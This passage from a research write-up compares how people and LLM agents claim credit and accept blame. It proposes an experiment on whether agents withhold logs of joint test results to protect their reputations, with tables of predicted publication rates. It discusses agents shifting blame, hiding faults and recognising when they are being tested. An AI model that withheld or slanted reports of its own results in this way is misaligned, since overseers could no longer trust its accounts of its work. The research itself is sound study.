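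*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares how people and language-model agents claim credit and accept blame. Each member of a pair was in a safer or riskier location, and the outcome was either a harvest or a capture. Each member judged how much of the outcome was their own doing. People in the safer location claimed 47% of the credit after a harvest but accepted only 30% of the blame after a capture. Agents in the safer location took 43% of each. Agents in the riskier location accepted somewhat less blame than credit.

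This looks fairer than the human pattern, but the agents chose the middle of the scale in 74% of trials, so they may have been giving a safe answer instead of weighing their responsibility. The outcome was also already known, so the agents could shift blame but not hide the failure.

### An experiment on disclosure rules

None of these experiments varies the rule by which agents decide whether to report a joint result. An experiment that did so could follow Avoyan and Onuchic's card game:

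1. Two agents test a program together. They both see a log of the result, which gives each agent a score of 0 or 1.
2. Each agent recommends publishing or withholding the log, under the unilateral rule, the consensus rule or the leader rule.
3. An observer who knows the rule sees either the log or a notice that the team withheld it, and estimates each agent's score.
4. In half of the teams, the agent with the higher estimate gets more work in later rounds. In the other half, the estimates have no consequences.

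The agents would have to learn about these consequences before the test. Documents like those Højmark and colleagues used would make the agents less likely to recognise the set-up as a test.

If agents vote only to protect their own reputations, the earlier examples predict the following results. In the first two rows, each agent has a 50% chance of a 1. The last row uses the earlier probabilities for opposed stakes.

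| Team | Published under the unilateral rule | Published under consensus | Silence belief under consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that share one score | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Different models with independent scores | 75% | 25% | 1/3 |
| Different models with opposed stakes | 95% | 5% | 0.47 |

Agents that always report honestly would publish everything in every row. Agents that voted at random could produce the same 75% and 25% as self-interested ones in the middle row, so publication rates alone would not distinguish the two. Researchers would also have to check whether each agent's vote depends on its own score, and whether this link is stronger when the observer's estimates have consequences. They would also have to confirm that agents understood the log, since an agent can't hide a fault it missed.

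Another version could test the theory's claim about effort. Before the result arrives, each agent could use some of its limited resources to check its colleague's work. If agents have career concerns and their effort helps only their colleague, they should check more under consensus than under the unilateral rule. Existing models might show no difference because they have never worked under either rule, so researchers could also train separate teams under each rule.

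Researchers can run large experiments cheaply with AI agents. They would need about 1,600 runs under each rule, far more than a laboratory could easily get from students, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reporting from 50% to 45%. But even thousands of runs with one model provide evidence about only that model. The conflicting results for o3 and Olmo 3 suggest that researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several models and several training runs before generalizing to AI agents.
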